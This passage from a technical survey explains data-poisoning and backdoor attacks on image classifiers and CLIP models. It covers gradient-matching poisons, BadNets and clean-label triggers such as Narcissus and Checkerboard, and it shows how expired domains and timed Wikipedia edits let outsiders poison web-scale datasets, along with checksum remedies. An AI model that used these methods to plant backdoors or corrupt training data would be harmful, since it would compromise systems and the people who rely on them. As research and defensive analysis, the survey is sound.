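A developer who trains from scratch starts with random parameters, so the attacker has no finished feature extractor to copy. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, got no successes at all from feature collision in this setting. They went back to the two-level problem that Biggio and colleagues had solved for support vector machines, but with a different goal for the attacker: a low loss on the target when it carries the attacker's label. Instead of following a whole training run, they looked two steps ahead:

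$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0;P),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1;P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_P L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

$P$ is the set of poison images, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the victim's loss on clean and poisoned data, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the target with the attacker's label. The step sizes are $\eta$ and $\gamma$. The last gradient is backpropagated through both training steps, so it measures how changing each poison pixel now would affect the target's classification two steps later.

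Poison images computed on one surrogate at one point in its training did not steer a newly initialised network, so Huang and colleagues averaged over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. After each change to the poison images, they trained every surrogate a little further and reset any that had reached the last stage to random parameters.

The attack changed pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 and shifted colours slightly. With 500 CIFAR-10 images altered (1% of the training set), it succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the two classes. The success rate dropped most as the altered share fell from 1% to 0.1%. When a pretrained network was fully fine-tuned, about 25 poison images in 50,000 were enough for a 100% success rate. In this setting, the poison images did not coincide with the target in feature space, but training still pushed the target towards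 their class. The attack also had some effect on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains classifiers on uploaded pictures using undisclosed methods. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the service's models gave the target the attacker's label more than 15% of the time.

The same method can stop a classifier from recognising a target as a member of its own class, as when people alter photographs of themselves so that a face-recognition system later fails to identify them. With 10% of CIFAR-10 altered, the trained networks failed to recognise the target bird every time and the target airplane 95% of the time. But 10% of CIFAR-10 is a whole class, so the attacker had altered every training picture in the target's class.

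### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own attack takes less than four hours and requires only one surrogate network, which can be one that someone else has trained and published.

If the attacker could put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label, it would contribute a gradient that pushes the network towards that label. Geiping and colleagues alter correctly labelled pictures so that their combined gradient points in the same direction. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and $g_P$ for the sum of the gradients from the poison images with their own correct labels. The attacker keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed and changes the pixels to minimise

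$$\mathcal{B} = 1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_P\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_P\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths because they change greatly during training. The attacker picks images from the class they want the classifier to assign to the target, adds random perturbations, and takes 250 steps to lower $\mathcal{B}$, clipping the pixels to the limit each time. The attacker repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the set with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

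Aligned gradients work because of what happens in one ordinary training step. If the victim moves the parameters by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the whole training loss, the loss on the target with the attacker's label changes to approximately

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\eta g)\;\approx\;L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\,g\rangle$$

When the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, a small enough step that lowers the victim's training loss also brings the target closer to the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the angle stays safely below 90 degrees and the steps are short enough, training lowers the attacker's loss until it levels off.

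The proof assumes alignment throughout training, but the attacker creates it for only one set of parameters. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured alignment during training. In a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, the inner product was negative for most of the run, because learning about airplanes and frogs in general raises a network's confidence that the target is an airplane. In the poisoned run, the inner product stayed positive throughout.

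On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the pictures altered and a perturbation limit of 16, the attack succeeded against 90% of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. MetaPoison reached 43%, the Bullseye Polytope objective 4% and feature collision 1%. On a six-layer network with a limit of 32, Bullseye Polytope reached 79% and feature collision 53%, so collision attacks can work against networks trained from scratch if the network is small and the perturbation is strong. Each figure comes from ten randomly drawn targets, with eight networks per target.

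Against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the training set poisoned and a limit of 8. All the poison images came from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes up only about 0.1% of the collection, so the attacker had altered roughly half of the training pictures for that class.

### The attacks under common test conditions

Researchers had tested these attacks on different networks, with different limits and often on a single pair of classes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt the original experiments with randomly drawn targets and classes, then changed one condition at a time. They tested feature collision on the small AlexNet with full fine-tuning, and Convex Polytope on a ResNet-18 with a frozen feature extractor.

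| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Data augmentation, Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Data augmentation, SGD | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Perturbation limit of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target picture mirrored | 7% | 40% |

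Data augmentation, a standard practice, means randomly cropping and mirroring the pictures during training. The rows for it also include rescaling the pixel values. Augmentation cut the success rate of Convex Polytope by more than half and that of feature collision by about half. An attacker can prepare for it by applying random crops and flips while computing the poison images. When Geiping and colleagues did this, their success rate against a victim who used augmentation rose from 33% to 91%, compared with 100% when the victim used none.

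Adam and SGD are two rules for turning gradients into training steps, and SGD is more common for image networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but when augmentation is used, their figures support this only for Convex Polytope. They give its success rate as 19% in one place and 12% in another, both well below 37%. For feature collision, the difference between 42% and 51% could easily be due to chance in 100 trials.

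They also enlarged the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000 while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. Success rates at the same poisoning rate are therefore comparable only when the training sets are also the same size.

Schwarzschild and colleagues gave every attack in their benchmark the same limit of 8 and the same targets. They poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, both for fine-tuning (25 of 2,500) and for training from scratch (500 of 50,000). The attacker had one surrogate model.

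| Attack | Frozen extractor, known (CIFAR-10) | Frozen extractor, unknown (CIFAR-10) | From scratch (CIFAR-10) | From scratch (TinyImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 9% | 2% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

Bullseye Polytope did well whenever the attacker knew the extractor. It also had the best result against models trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but that test had 25 trials, too few to distinguish it from gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching was the only attack that clearly worked against models trained from scratch. Its success rate averaged 26%, ranging from 45% against ResNet-18, the surrogate's own architecture, to 8% against VGG11, an older design. Geiping and colleagues reported twice the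 45% figure for ResNet-18 at the same poisoning rate, but their perturbation limit was twice as high and they tested far fewer targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test MetaPoison.

Attacks on unknown architectures are probably stronger than the benchmark suggests, because an attacker can use more than one surrogate. In a further test with 250 poison images, 10% of the fine-tuning set, using several surrogate architectures raised the success rate of feature collision from 17% to 69% against networks the attacker had not seen. Geiping and colleagues raised the success rate of gradient matching against VGG11 from 8% to 35% with six surrogates, but these included VGG11, so the architecture was no longer unknown.

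### How many pictures, and of what

Outside the laboratory, an attacker may struggle to supply enough pictures. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. For each class, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. An attacker who poisoned 10% of one class in a collection of 1,000 equally sized classes would poison 0.01% of the whole collection, a fifth of the lowest ImageNet rate quoted above.

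It is also a large step from these experiments to current image models. Apart from Google's service, whose design was hidden, the attacked models were convolutional networks trained on labelled collections, the largest of which was ImageNet. When Geiping and colleagues tested Google's service on ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned and a high limit of 32, the attacker's label was the top answer in one of five runs.

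Another obstacle is that the attacker needs the exact test picture. Both attacks in the first table failed in most trials when the target was simply mirrored. Aghakhani and colleagues addressed this by averaging the features of several photographs of the target and centring the poison images on that average. They tested the method on pictures of cars taken from all sides, using five poison images. Against frozen extractors, using five views of a car instead of one raised the success rate on views the attacker had not used by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%.

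## How does a classifier learn to respond to a hidden trigger?

With a backdoor, the attacker doesn't need the test picture in advance, because the trigger, such as a small coloured square, works on any picture. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the training images, stamped a small pattern on the copies, gave them the label that the trigger should produce, and trained the network on the original training set plus the copies.

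Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays another company to train a network and checks its accuracy before accepting it. This attacker runs the training and so has more control than someone who only posts pictures. In some runs, the researchers had to adjust the training settings before the network would fit the poisoned data. But an attacker doesn't need to control the training. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 by changing only the pictures and their labels.

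In the simplest test by Gu and colleagues, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an MNIST digit, where the original images are always dark. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The trigger failed on at most 0.09% of test digits, and the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

### Why the network adopts the trigger

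Suppose one of the network's internal numbers, $z$, is 1 when a picture contains the trigger and 0 when it doesn't, and the network adds $wz$ to its score for the attacker's class, $t$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight $w$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in P}\big(1-p_t(x_i)\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of poison samples, $N$ is the number of training images and $p_t(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $t$. Clean pictures have $z=0$, so they drop out of the sum. Every poison sample pushes $w$ up, and no picture pushes it down. Ordinary mislabelled dogs, by contrast, have to compete with all the correctly labelled ones.

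Suppose the network gives a dog photograph a probability of 0.95 for "dog" and 0.03 for "cat". If the attacker adds the trigger and labels the photograph "cat", training on it pushes $w$ up with a strength of 0.97. The network's answer changes to "cat" once $w$ exceeds $\ln(0.95/0.03)\approx 3.5$. The push is still about 0.5 at that point, so training keeps increasing $w$ beyond the value needed to change the answer. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stays the same because $z$ is 0 for them, so $w$ has no effect.

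A real network isn't given $z$, so it has to learn to detect the trigger using parameters that it also uses for ordinary pictures, which can reduce its accuracy. Gu and colleagues found such detectors in their networks. Some first-layer filters in the MNIST networks responded specifically to the trigger, and a network for traffic signs had three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present.

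### Stickers on traffic signs

The traffic-sign network had to find signs in photographs taken from a car and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues used a US collection of 8,612 images and tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They pasted a trigger onto stop signs in the training images and labelled them as speed-limit signs.

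| Trigger | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the average accuracy on clean signs as comparable to the ordinary network's, which is fair for the yellow square and the flower. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points, so a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed.

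They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger pasted in digitally can carry over to a physical sticker, but one photograph can't show how often it would work at other distances or in other light.

The backdoor partly survived further training. Gu and colleagues took a US sign network that had been trained to give random wrong labels to signs with the trigger, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the rest on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network built the same way from a US network without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the trigger.

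### Backdoors in simpler classifiers

Backdoors don't require deep networks. Khan and Abusaqer, whose label-flipping experiments lowered the accuracy of two simple classifiers, also tested a backdoor on the same small subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They took 5%, 10% or 20% of the 8,000 training images, all from classes other than 0, added a white 3-by-3-pixel square to the bottom right corner of each, and relabelled them as class 0. They measured success by adding the square to test images from those other classes.

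| Dataset | Model | Success at 5% | Success at 10% | Success at 20% | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 98.56% | 98.89% | 98.84% | 90.05% | 89.80% |
| MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 99.61% | 99.56% | 99.56% | 84.00% | 82.85% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.75% | 94.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 96.67% | 98.83% | 98.67% | 82.95% | 82.00% |
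| Fashion-MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 99.28% | 99.50% | 99.39% | 76.65% | 73.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 99.22% | 100% | 100% | 84.55% | 84.45% |

On MNIST, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7 points, while the backdoor at the same poisoning rate lowered it by a quarter of a point. Logistic regression is close to the simplified model above, since it can give the corner pixels their own large weights. Flipped labels barely affected the random forest, but it learned the trigger at least as well as the other models, so resistance to random label noise doesn't protect against backdoors.

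Attack success was already near its maximum at a 5% poisoning rate, which suggests that a much lower rate would have been enough. Khan and Abusaqer didn't test lower rates, and they used one random seed for all their experiments.

### When the labels are correct

The poisoned stop signs carry an obviously wrong label, so a person who checks them can spot the attack. An attacker might avoid this by adding the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, but this works badly. If the network is already 95% sure that a picture shows a cat, the gradient from adding a trigger to that picture pushes $w$ up with a strength of only 0.05, about a nineteenth of the push from the mislabelled dog. Training also never requires the trigger to outweigh evidence of a dog, as it must during the attack.

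Turner and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. Even when they stamped the trigger on a quarter of the pictures in the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) had to alter about 70% of a class to get above 90% this way. That lowered accuracy on clean pictures of the class from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. When Turner and colleagues altered every picture in a class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified all clean pictures of that class.

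### Making the object harder to learn

Turner and colleagues' solution was to make the object itself less useful for training. Before adding the trigger, they changed each picture $x$ so that a separately trained surrogate network would be as wrong as possible about its correct label $y$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(x',y)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ was 300, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so this allowed a typical change of about 5 to each. People could still see what the pictures showed. Because the network now gave the correct class a low probability, $1-p_t$ was large again, and training strongly reinforced the network's response to the trigger.

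With 75 such pictures (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set), the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. The trigger in this test was a clearly visible black-and-white pattern in one corner. Random cropping and mirroring during training made this trigger almost useless, so Turner and colleagues repeated the pattern in all four corners. They also made it much fainter. This version needed about 300 pictures (0.6% of the training set) and worked best when they used the full-strength pattern at test time.

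The training losses support Turner and colleagues' explanation. With the trigger, the loss on the poisoned pictures was no higher than on clean ones. When they removed the trigger from the same pictures, the loss stayed high throughout training. The network had therefore learned to classify these pictures by the trigger rather than by the object.

The researchers also tried blending pictures towards another class with a generative model, which worked less well. They suspect the blended pictures were too blurry. A network trained on blurry pictures can get by with a weak link between trigger and class, which isn't enough to override a clear picture of something else. Adding random noise showed the same pattern, with a little helping the attack and a lot ruining it.

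An attacker can also choose to poison pictures that are already hard to learn. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and counted how often it "forgot" each picture, meaning that it misclassified the picture after previously getting it right. They then added a BadNets-style patch to 1% of the training pictures, all correctly labelled. The attack's success rate was 37% when they chose the pictures at random and 72% when they chose the most often forgotten ones. It rose to 82% when they also considered which classes the network had mistaken each picture for.

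### A trigger that resembles the class

Zeng and colleagues changed the trigger instead of the object. They searched for one faint pattern $\delta$ that makes a surrogate network $f$ more confident about every picture in the target class:

$$\delta^\star=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{x\in D_t} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

Here $D_t$ is a set of pictures from the target class and $\epsilon$ is 16 out of 255. Almost the same calculation produces the class-wide patterns in unlearnable examples. If the class is "bird", the pattern contains features that networks use to recognise birds. Any network that learns to recognise birds is therefore already partly sensitive to the pattern, so $w$ in the simplified model starts well above zero.

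The attacker needs pictures from only one class. For the attack on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on a different collection with no classes in common, then briefly fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 birds. They compared the result with the dirty-label BadNets attack at the same dose:

| Training set | Altered images | Narcissus | BadNets, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 (0.05%) | 97.36% | 88.12% |
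| PubFig (faces) | 3 of 12,454 (0.024%) | 99.89% | 0.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 (0.05%) | 85.81% | 0.39% |

The trigger was three times as strong at test time as in training, on the assumption that people inspect training pictures more closely than those sent to a running system. The attacker didn't need to guess the victim model's architecture. Across nine combinations of surrogate and victim models on CIFAR-10, the success rate ranged from 82% to 100%.

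Other researchers have adapted feature collision and gradient matching to backdoors. They alter correctly labelled pictures to match the features or gradients of pictures with the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training set. Zeng and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time at the doses in the table, even though the team measured success only on the class that each attack was built to misclassify.

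### Checkerboard

Both Narcissus and Turner and colleagues' method require a surrogate network. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derived a trigger with a formula, without training a network or looking at any pictures. They reasoned that the victim will learn a pattern most easily if it stands out from the ways in which photographs normally differ from one another. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so the pattern should make neighbours as different as possible. If $g_i$ is the pattern's value at pixel $i$, between −1 and 1, the main quantity to maximise is

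$$\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2$$

over all pairs of pixels that are next to each other horizontally or vertically. A pair contributes at most 4, when one pixel is at 1 and the other at −1. A checkerboard of single pixels reaches this maximum for every pair at once.

Yang and colleagues added a faint checkerboard to 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures from one class, changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. They then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the whole set. When test pictures from the other nine classes carried the trigger at the same strength, the network assigned 95.72% of them to the attacker's class. Accuracy on clean pictures was 94.55%, compared with 94.14% for an unpoisoned network. The result is an average over five runs, and the average over all ten possible target classes was 93%. Altering a single picture gave a 74% success rate. The same trigger affected at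 most 5.2% of pictures on an unpoisoned network, so the poisoned network learned this response in training.

The theory predicts the best pattern but not how well other patterns work. Random noise of the same strength succeeded less than 1% of the time, as expected. But vertical stripes succeeded 84% of the time and horizontal stripes 58%, although the two are equivalent under the formula. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation can't by itself show which trigger a network will learn best.

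Their other main test used ImageNet-100, a set of 129,395 larger photographs in 100 classes. They changed pixel values in 520 pictures by up to 16 out of 255. The attack then succeeded 83.76% of the time, or 98.14% with a trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time. With 460 altered pictures and the normal-strength trigger, it succeeded 59% of the time.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the poisoning rate was

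$$\frac{20}{50{,}000}=0.04\%$$

of the training set. According to Zeng and colleagues, earlier studies mostly used rates of 5% to 20%, which encouraged a belief that backdoors need about 5%. On CIFAR-10 that would be 2,500 pictures, or 125 times as many. But the 5% figure was a habit of experimenters more than a measured minimum. Turner and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that about 75 pictures with false labels (0.15%) were enough on CIFAR-10, and Zeng and colleagues got 88% with 25. What Checkerboard adds is that a similarly small number can work with correct labels and almost no computation.

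The ImageNet-100 result is less alarming than its poisoning rate makes it seem, because the 520 poisoned pictures were 0.4% of the whole set but 40% of the 1,300 pictures in the target class. The 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures were only 0.4% of their target class. Few outsiders could supply 40% of the pictures of any one subject, judging by Schwarzschild and colleagues' count of Google Images sources.

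The attack's success also depends on the kind of network. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 20 checkerboard pictures succeeded only 36% of the time against ViT-Small, a transformer (a newer design than the convolutional network), and 100 pictures raised this to 54%. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers learn everything less well, including the trigger, when the training set has so few pictures and the pictures are so small. On ImageNet-100, they fine-tuned three pretrained networks, including one transformer, on the poisoned set, and the success rates were all between 79% and 85%.

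Attacks are hard to compare across papers because test conditions can differ widely. When Yang and colleagues ran Narcissus on CIFAR-10, it succeeded less than 1% of the time, against 97% in the original paper, but they used 20 pictures instead of 25, a fainter trigger and at most half the amplification. Partly for this reason, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 18 such methods, proposes a standard way to report results.

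### Getting the trigger to the model

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can edit the image file the model receives. A physical trigger has to be captured by a camera, so its colours change, it loses detail and its angle varies. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, report that objects such as sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts can work very well as triggers, but that results depend on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

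A pattern that covers the whole picture is especially hard to reproduce in the physical world. For their physical test, Zeng and colleagues confined the trigger to a small square and optimised it over random positions, rotations and changes of hue. They also had to drop the threefold amplification, because nobody can control the exact pixel values a camera records. They report that the attack works on real objects.

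The fine checkerboard would probably do worse. When Yang and colleagues strongly blurred the test pictures, its success rate fell to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and about 10% on ImageNet-100. A coarser checkerboard with squares two pixels wide had a success rate of 51% to 71% on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, but it needed 100 poison samples instead of 20.

Anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign or on their own suitcase. To use a trigger like the checkerboard, the attacker has to submit the picture as a file, for example by uploading it to an online service, or break into the system between the camera and the model.

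## Can an outsider alter training sets collected from the web?

Almost every experiment described so far began with the poison samples already in the training set. CIFAR-10 is a finished file, and an outsider has no obvious way to add a picture to it. The large image-caption collections are more open to outsiders, because many of them store web addresses instead of pictures. LAION-400M is a list of about 408 million addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the picture appeared. Anyone who wants to train on it runs a program that downloads whatever picture is at each address.

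Maintainers publish lists of picture addresses and captions because storing the pictures is expensive and sharing them raises privacy and copyright problems. The captions stay fixed once the maintainers compile the list, but each picture comes from whoever controls its address on the day of the download.

### Buying lapsed domains

If the owner of a domain name, such as example.org, stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the addresses listed in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainers saw one picture and people who download it later get another. The attacker can't change the dataset's captions or add links to it.

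"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" looked up every domain in ten collections and counted the pictures on domains that had expired and were for sale. It then calculated what share of each collection someone could control by spending $1,000 on those domains, starting with the ones that offered the most pictures per dollar. The last column of this report's table multiplies that share by the size of the collection to give the number of pictures.

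| Collection | Released | Links | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
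| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

A larger share of an older collection is for sale because more of its domains have expired, but the same money buys far more pictures in a newer one. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and even on the day of its release, 0.1% of its pictures were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

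The attack only reaches people who download the pictures after the purchase, so Carlini and colleagues also measured how often that happens. They bought six expired domains from each collection, answered every request with "not found", and logged who sent it. To filter out search engines, they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the links they controlled and at least half of that address's requests were for those links. By this count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. CC3M had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least 10. People rarely downloaded the billion-picture lists whole, but many downloaded subsets of them, such as LAION-Aesthetics.

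### Timing an edit

Some training sets come from websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids crawlers and instead publishes a snapshot of its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit stays in the snapshot permanently if the article is copied before they revert it. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning.

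The snapshot takes nearly a day, and the programs that make it go through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore predict when they will reach article $i$:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + \big(t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}}\big)$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the snapshot, and "prev" marks the times for the previous one. If the last snapshot reached an article after seven hours, the next will probably reach it after about seven hours. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. From these errors and how quickly past edits were reverted, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

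The researchers made no edits themselves, and their estimate doesn't account for blocked accounts or limits on how fast one person can edit. They consider such high rates unlikely in practice. This attack matters more for language models than for image models, although some image-caption collections index many pictures from Wikipedia articles.

### What the remedies cost

Carlini and colleagues recommend checksums as a defense against lapsed domains. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel of a picture gives a different code. The dataset's maintainers publish a checksum with each link, and the downloader discards any picture whose checksum doesn't match.

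Checking checksums stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards every picture that a website has resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the original CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those were identical to the originals. Checking would therefore discard 1.8 million available pictures, nearly all presumably harmless. A looser code that tolerates resizing would keep more, but attackers can design pictures to match it. Checksums also don't detect pictures that were already poisoned when the maintainers indexed them.

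For Wikipedia, one remedy is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an edit made at a random moment would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time ($1-2.5/24$), provided the attacker doesn't keep putting it back from new accounts. The other remedy is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Around 50% of reversions happen within five minutes and about 90% within a day, but articles that few people watch would remain exposed.

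By the time the paper appeared at a 2024 security conference, six collections had added checksums: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-400M's maintainers kept checking optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large collections released after the first version of the paper had no checksums. PubFig and FaceScrub had them, but most of the popular download scripts for those two collections ignored them. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the procedure.

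The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that every large collection released in the previous decade lacked those protections.

### How a caption becomes a label

Controlling 0.01% of a collection is useful only if so few pictures can change a model. CLIP is the best-studied case. It has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption, and it learns to give matching pairs similar lists. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the contrastive loss is

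$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{jk}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{kj}}}\right],\qquad s_{jk}=\frac{\langle u_j,v_k\rangle}{\tau}$$

where $u_j$ is the list for picture $j$, $v_k$ is the list for caption $k$, and both have length one. The inner product $\langle u_j,v_k\rangle$ is larger the more alike the two lists are, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor that the model learns. The first logarithm compares each picture with all the captions in the batch, and the second compares each caption with all the pictures.

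Take a batch of three pairs with the captions "a dog on a lawn", "a cat on a sofa" and "a bowl of apples". Suppose the dog photograph scores 4, 2 and 0 against them. The first fraction turns these scores into shares:

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^2+e^0}=0.867,\qquad \frac{e^2}{e^4+e^2+e^0}=0.117,\qquad \frac{e^0}{e^4+e^2+e^0}=0.016$$

If the photograph came with the dog caption, its loss is $-\log 0.867\approx 0.14$ and training changes the model little. If an attacker posted it with the apple caption, and the dog caption belongs to another picture in the batch, the scores are the same but the loss is $-\log 0.016\approx 4.1$. Training then pushes the apple score up with a strength of 0.98 and the dog score down with a strength of 0.87. The calculation is the same as for a mislabelled picture in an ordinary classifier, except that the captions in the batch replace the classes.

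To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose caption CLIP scores highest for the picture. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no further training on those classes. If training has taught CLIP to match a photograph with captions about apples, it will classify that photograph as an apple.

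### Three pictures in three million

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP models by choosing a target picture and a wrong class, collecting captions that mentioned the class, and adding the picture to the training set once with each caption. The captions have to vary because, with a single caption, training could lower the loss by moving the caption's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) towards the picture's, which might hardly change. With many different captions, it is easier to move the picture's embedding than all of theirs.

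Researchers trained 32 models on CC3M, a set of 3 million image-caption pairs, and counted how many put the target image in the attacker's chosen class, out of ImageNet's 1,000. With three poison samples in the set (0.0001%), 40% did. In a set of 15 million pairs, 15 poison samples succeeded 20% of the time. For a backdoor, the researchers pasted a small checkerboard patch on different pictures and captioned them with descriptions of the attacker's class. With 300 of these in CC3M (0.01%), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

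Carlini and Terzis contrast these rates with the roughly 1% that earlier clean-label attacks on classifiers needed. But their own attack is dirty-label and adds the test picture itself to the training set, which usually works on ordinary classifiers too. Their backdoor didn't need unusually few pictures either, since Zeng and colleagues needed only 25 mislabelled pictures on CIFAR-10. CLIP's training data are more exposed mainly because nobody reads the captions. Developers remove duplicate pictures automatically, but adding faint noise to a copy gets it past a filter for exact copies.

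The number of poisoned pictures an attacker needs also depends on the details of training. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) reached a 95% success rate with only 75 pictures carrying a trigger in the same collection of 3 million pairs. They trained for about twice as many passes over the data, and their poison captions followed templates such as "a photo of a banana", similar to those used for zero-shot classification.

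### The test on LAION-400M

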